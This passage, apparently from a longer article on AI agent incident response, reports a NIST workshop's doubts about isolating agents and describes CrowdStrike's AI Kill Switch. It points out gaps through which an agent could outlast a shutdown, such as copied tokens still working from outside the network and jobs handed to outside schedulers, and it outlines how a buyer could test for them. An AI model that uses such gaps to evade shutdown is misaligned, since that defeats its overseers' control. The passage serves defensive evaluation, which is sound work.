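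ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop doubted whether isolating a single machine would contain an agent connected to several services. It also reports that the workshop report lists credential revocation among the areas needing more attention. Participants discussed tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident. Such an exercise may reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to revoke an agent's access, but it can't detect a gateway that is still using outdated permissions.

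### A commercial kill switch

The security company CrowdStrike sells an AI Kill Switch for stopping agents as part of Falcon Guardian, its platform for monitoring an organization's agents. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, a security team can use it to terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from launching again and cut off its access to the company's network. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga told Cybernews that the harder parts are knowing which agent to stop, stopping it in time, and proving afterwards what it did.

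The description covers the agent's process and network access, but no step that voids credentials at their issuers. If the product has no such step, a copy of the agent's token could keep working from a machine outside the company's network, and a job the agent had handed to an outside scheduler could still run. CrowdStrike's statement that the tool stops agents is also a static declaration. A buyer can test it by using the kill switch as the command in step 4, then probing from outside the network with the agent's token and a helper's credential, and waiting to see whether a queued job still writes to the database.
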